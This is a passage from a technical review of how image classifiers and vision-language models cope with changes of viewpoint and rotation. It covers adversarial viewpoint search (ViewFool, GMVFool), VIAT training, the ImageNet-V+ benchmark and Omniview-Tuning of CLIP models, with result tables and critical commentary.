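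The improvement did not extend to other transformations. Every version lost accuracy as the rotation grew to 20 degrees. The original network and a version that keeps the spatial layout of the features did best, with accuracies above 62%, and Multi did worst. The modified networks also did no better than the original when the pictures changed in size. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues conclude that building in invariance works better than data augmentation, but they did not compare their networks with ones trained on augmented data.

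### Searching over a distribution of viewpoints

A photograph doesn't show every side of an object, so searching over viewpoints requires a 3D model. In *Strike (with) a Pose* (2019), Alcorn and colleagues used 3D models and a differentiable renderer to compute how the loss changes with an object's pose. They found that classifiers were highly susceptible to changes of viewpoint. According to Ruan, Dong and colleagues in *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023), Alcorn's group also tried adversarial training, which helped with the training objects but generalised poorly to new ones.

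*ViewFool* (Dong, 2022) removed the need for ready-made 3D models. It fits a neural radiance field, a network that gives the colour and density at any point in space, to photographs of an object from several sides, then uses it to render the object from new viewpoints. ViewFool also searches for a distribution of harmful viewpoints instead of a single worst one.

Ruan and colleagues built a training method, VIAT, on this idea. A viewpoint $v$ consists of six numbers, three for the camera's rotation and three for its position. If $R_i(v)$ is the picture of object $i$ from that viewpoint, VIAT solves

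$$\min_w\sum_i\max_{p_i}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{v\sim p_i}\,L\big(w,R_i(v),y_i\big)+\lambda H(p_i)\Big],$$

where $p_i$ is a distribution of viewpoints and $H$ is its entropy, which is larger when the viewpoints are more spread out. Without the entropy term, the best distribution would put all its weight on the worst viewpoint. Ruan and colleagues give two reasons for avoiding this. A single rendering may mislead the classifier only because it differs from the real object, and a network trained on a narrow set of viewpoints may overfit to them.

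The entropy term probably contributes little to the spread of viewpoints. In the exact solution, the density of a viewpoint is proportional to $e^{L/\lambda}$. With the $\lambda$ of 0.01 used in the experiments, a viewpoint whose loss is 0.1 lower than another's gets about 1/22,000 of its density. The form of the distribution seems to matter more. ViewFool uses a single Gaussian, while VIAT's search, GMVFool, uses a mixture of several, which can cover separate peaks of the loss. For a ResNet-50, going from one Gaussian to five raised the entropy from −10.17 to −0.69, while the share of successful attacks barely changed (92.13% and 91.56%). Random search succeeded 64.12% of the time.

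The training goes through these steps:

1. Draw 100 viewpoints from an object's current mixture and render the object from each.
2. Run the renderings through the classifier and compute the losses.
3. Move the Gaussians towards the viewpoints with high losses and adjust their widths and weights. This step estimates the direction from the losses alone, without gradients through the classifier or the renderer.
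4. Repeat the first three steps 50 times for every object at the start of training. In later passes, make ten repetitions for one randomly chosen object per class.
5. Draw viewpoints from the mixtures and train on the renderings together with ordinary photographs, in a ratio of 1 to 32.

The method also sometimes uses one object's mixture for another object in the same class because, for example, the angles that make one sofa hard to recognise are similar to those for other sofas. *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023), an extended version of the paper, reports that GMVFool takes three minutes per object on one graphics processor, compared with eight hours for ViewFool.

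Before VIAT, another method applied adversarial rotation training to point clouds, which describe an object by the 3D coordinates of points on its surface. That method shares harmful rotations between different classes, whereas VIAT shares them only within a class. Rotating a point cloud only requires multiplying its coordinates by a matrix, so the search needs no renderer and leaves no empty corners to fill.

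### What viewpoint training gains

For VIAT, Ruan and colleagues made IM3D, a collection of 1,000 synthetic objects in 100 ImageNet classes. Nine objects per class were for training and one for testing. The camera could go all the way around an object. The figures for harmful viewpoints are accuracies on renderings from the distributions that GMVFool found, so they do not show how many objects a network recognises from every side:

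| Training | ResNet-50, ImageNet photos | ResNet-50, searched viewpoints | ViT-B/16, ImageNet photos | ViT-B/16, searched viewpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.60% | 8.98% | 92.88% | 29.10% |
| With common viewpoints | 85.76% | 19.30% | 92.78% | 46.48% |
| With random viewpoints | 85.82% | 33.52% | 92.78% | 67.34% |
| VIAT, ViewFool search | 85.66% | 58.75% | 92.70% | 82.03% |
| VIAT, GMVFool search | 85.70% | 59.61% | 92.56% | 83.13% |

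Training on random viewpoints helps a lot, and searching for harmful ones adds another 26 points for the ResNet-50 and 16 for the vision transformer. These gaps are convincing even with only 100 test objects, but the difference of about one point between the two searches is too small to be. Accuracy on photographs hardly changes, probably because photographs still make up 97% of the training images. By contrast, augmenting with random rotations and shifts lowered natural accuracy by ten points in Engstrom's ImageNet experiment.

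VIAT's gains are much smaller on existing image collections, where no new search is run for viewpoints that fool the network. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in unusual poses, accuracy was 35.92% after standard training, 36.02% with random viewpoints and 37.39% with VIAT. On CO3D, a set of video frames of real objects, the figures were 64.68%, 64.90% and 66.04%. VIAT also gained about 1.5 points on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings and other artistic renditions, so part of the improvement may have little to do with viewpoint. On videos of five everyday objects, the gain ranged from half a point for shoes to 5.5 points for cameras.

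ImageNet-V+ is a fixed benchmark of about 100,000 renderings from harmful viewpoints. Ruan and colleagues found these viewpoints by attacking a standard ViT-B/16, so they were not chosen to fool other networks. None of the 40 ImageNet networks they tested exceeded 29.37% accuracy. A VIAT-trained ViT-B/16 reached 75.49%, but VIAT trains on nine tenths of the IM3D objects shown in the benchmark.

The VIAT-trained ResNet-50 reached only 31.28% on this benchmark, but 59.61% under a search aimed at it directly. A direct search should be the harder test, so GMVFool may miss many of the trained network's failures. The two tests may also differ in other ways, since the standard ViT-B/16 scored 29.10% on one and 11.80% on the other, even though both searches targeted that type of network. A dense grid of viewpoints around each test object would give a more reliable figure.

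### Vision-language models and scale

Models such as CLIP learn to match images with captions, and can then classify an image by comparing it with the class names. On ImageNet-V+, Ruan and colleagues measured an accuracy of 37.99% for a CLIP model with a ViT-B/16 image network and 48.49% for a larger one. The largest version of BLIP-2, a later model, reached 57.92%. It did better than any of the ordinary ImageNet networks, but well below its own 83.76% on renderings of the same objects from viewpoints that were not chosen by a search.

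Pretraining matters as well as size. *Omniview-Tuning* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2024) compares four CLIP models with image networks of the same size, ViT-L/14. OpenAI's CLIP and OpenCLIP have almost the same ImageNet accuracy (75.4% and 75.2%), but reach 45.8% and 53.2% on ImageNet-V+. MetaCLIP reaches 79.1% on ImageNet and 66.4% on ImageNet-V+. Scale and pretraining therefore seem to help more with viewpoints than OpenCLIP's data did with small shifts. However, all these models were tested on viewpoints found by a search against another network, and a new search against each model would probably lower its score.

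Omniview-Tuning adapts worst-case training to such models. It uses 4.6 million images of almost 100,000 objects, with up to about 100 views of each, so it can select harmful views without rendering new ones. Before each pass through the data, it computes the features $z_{ij}$ of every view $j$ of object $i$ and a weighted centre $c_i$. It then picks the five views furthest from the centre, the set $O_i$, and minimises

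$$L_{\text{match}}+\lambda\sum_i\sum_{j\in O_i}\max\big(d(z_{ij},c_i)+m,\,0\big),$$

where $L_{\text{match}}$ is CLIP's usual loss for matching images with captions, $d$ is a distance between features and $m$ is a margin. The second term is an invariance penalty on the most extreme views. Training changes only a few million added parameters and leaves the original weights alone.

| Model | Tuned | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-V+ | Real photos, unusual poses |
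|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | No | 66.5% | 75.8% | 37.1% | 46.9% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | Yes | 67.8% | 65.0% | 59.5% | 52.8% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | No | 75.2% | 83.7% | 53.2% | 52.4% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | Yes | 77.3% | 79.2% | 69.8% | 57.3% |
| MetaCLIP ViT-L/14 | No | 79.1% | 84.1% | 66.4% | 58.9% |
| MetaCLIP ViT-L/14 | Yes | 77.7% | 84.0% | 75.4% | 57.0% |

The training data include objects from IM3D, the source of ImageNet-V+, so the large gains on that benchmark may overstate the improvement. On real photographs, OpenCLIP gains five to six points, while MetaCLIP loses two. The smaller OpenCLIP model also loses almost 11 points on CIFAR-100.

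Choosing the most extreme views made little difference. Averaged over four viewpoint benchmarks, the smaller OpenCLIP scored 52.6% with this selection, 51.5% when Ruan and colleagues picked the views at random, and 51.9% when they also picked the centre at random. So nearly all of the gain comes from the multi-view data and the penalty. These benchmarks may understate the value of selection, since none of them tests views chosen because the tuned model fails on them.

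Ruan and colleagues also used different versions of CLIP as the image network of LLaVA-7B, a model that answers questions about pictures, and checked whether its captions named the right object. On ImageNet-V+, the captions did so for 20.4% of pictures with the original CLIP and 26.4% with the tuned one. With two versions adversarially trained against pixel changes, they did so for 8.7% and 12.7%. Those two versions also did worse on ordinary renderings, which explains part of the drop, but the results give no evidence that robustness to pixel changes carries over to viewpoint. On real photographs of unusual poses, tuning made almost no difference (46.4% and 46.5%).

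These tests measure object recognition, which is a different task from naming the angle of a rotated picture. A model whose features are identical for an upright and a tilted dog can recognise both but cannot distinguish the tilted one from the upright one. Training for invariance could therefore make a model worse at naming angles. Poor answers about an image's rotation are not evidence that the model fails to recognise rotated objects.

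Omniview-Tuning comes closest to worst-case spatial training of a vision-language model, but there seems to be no published attempt to train one on the worst rotations and shifts of the image itself. The models in these tests are also several generations older than the multimodal models of late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems. Running the 775-point grid on a current open-weight model would be a good first step and would take fairly little compute.
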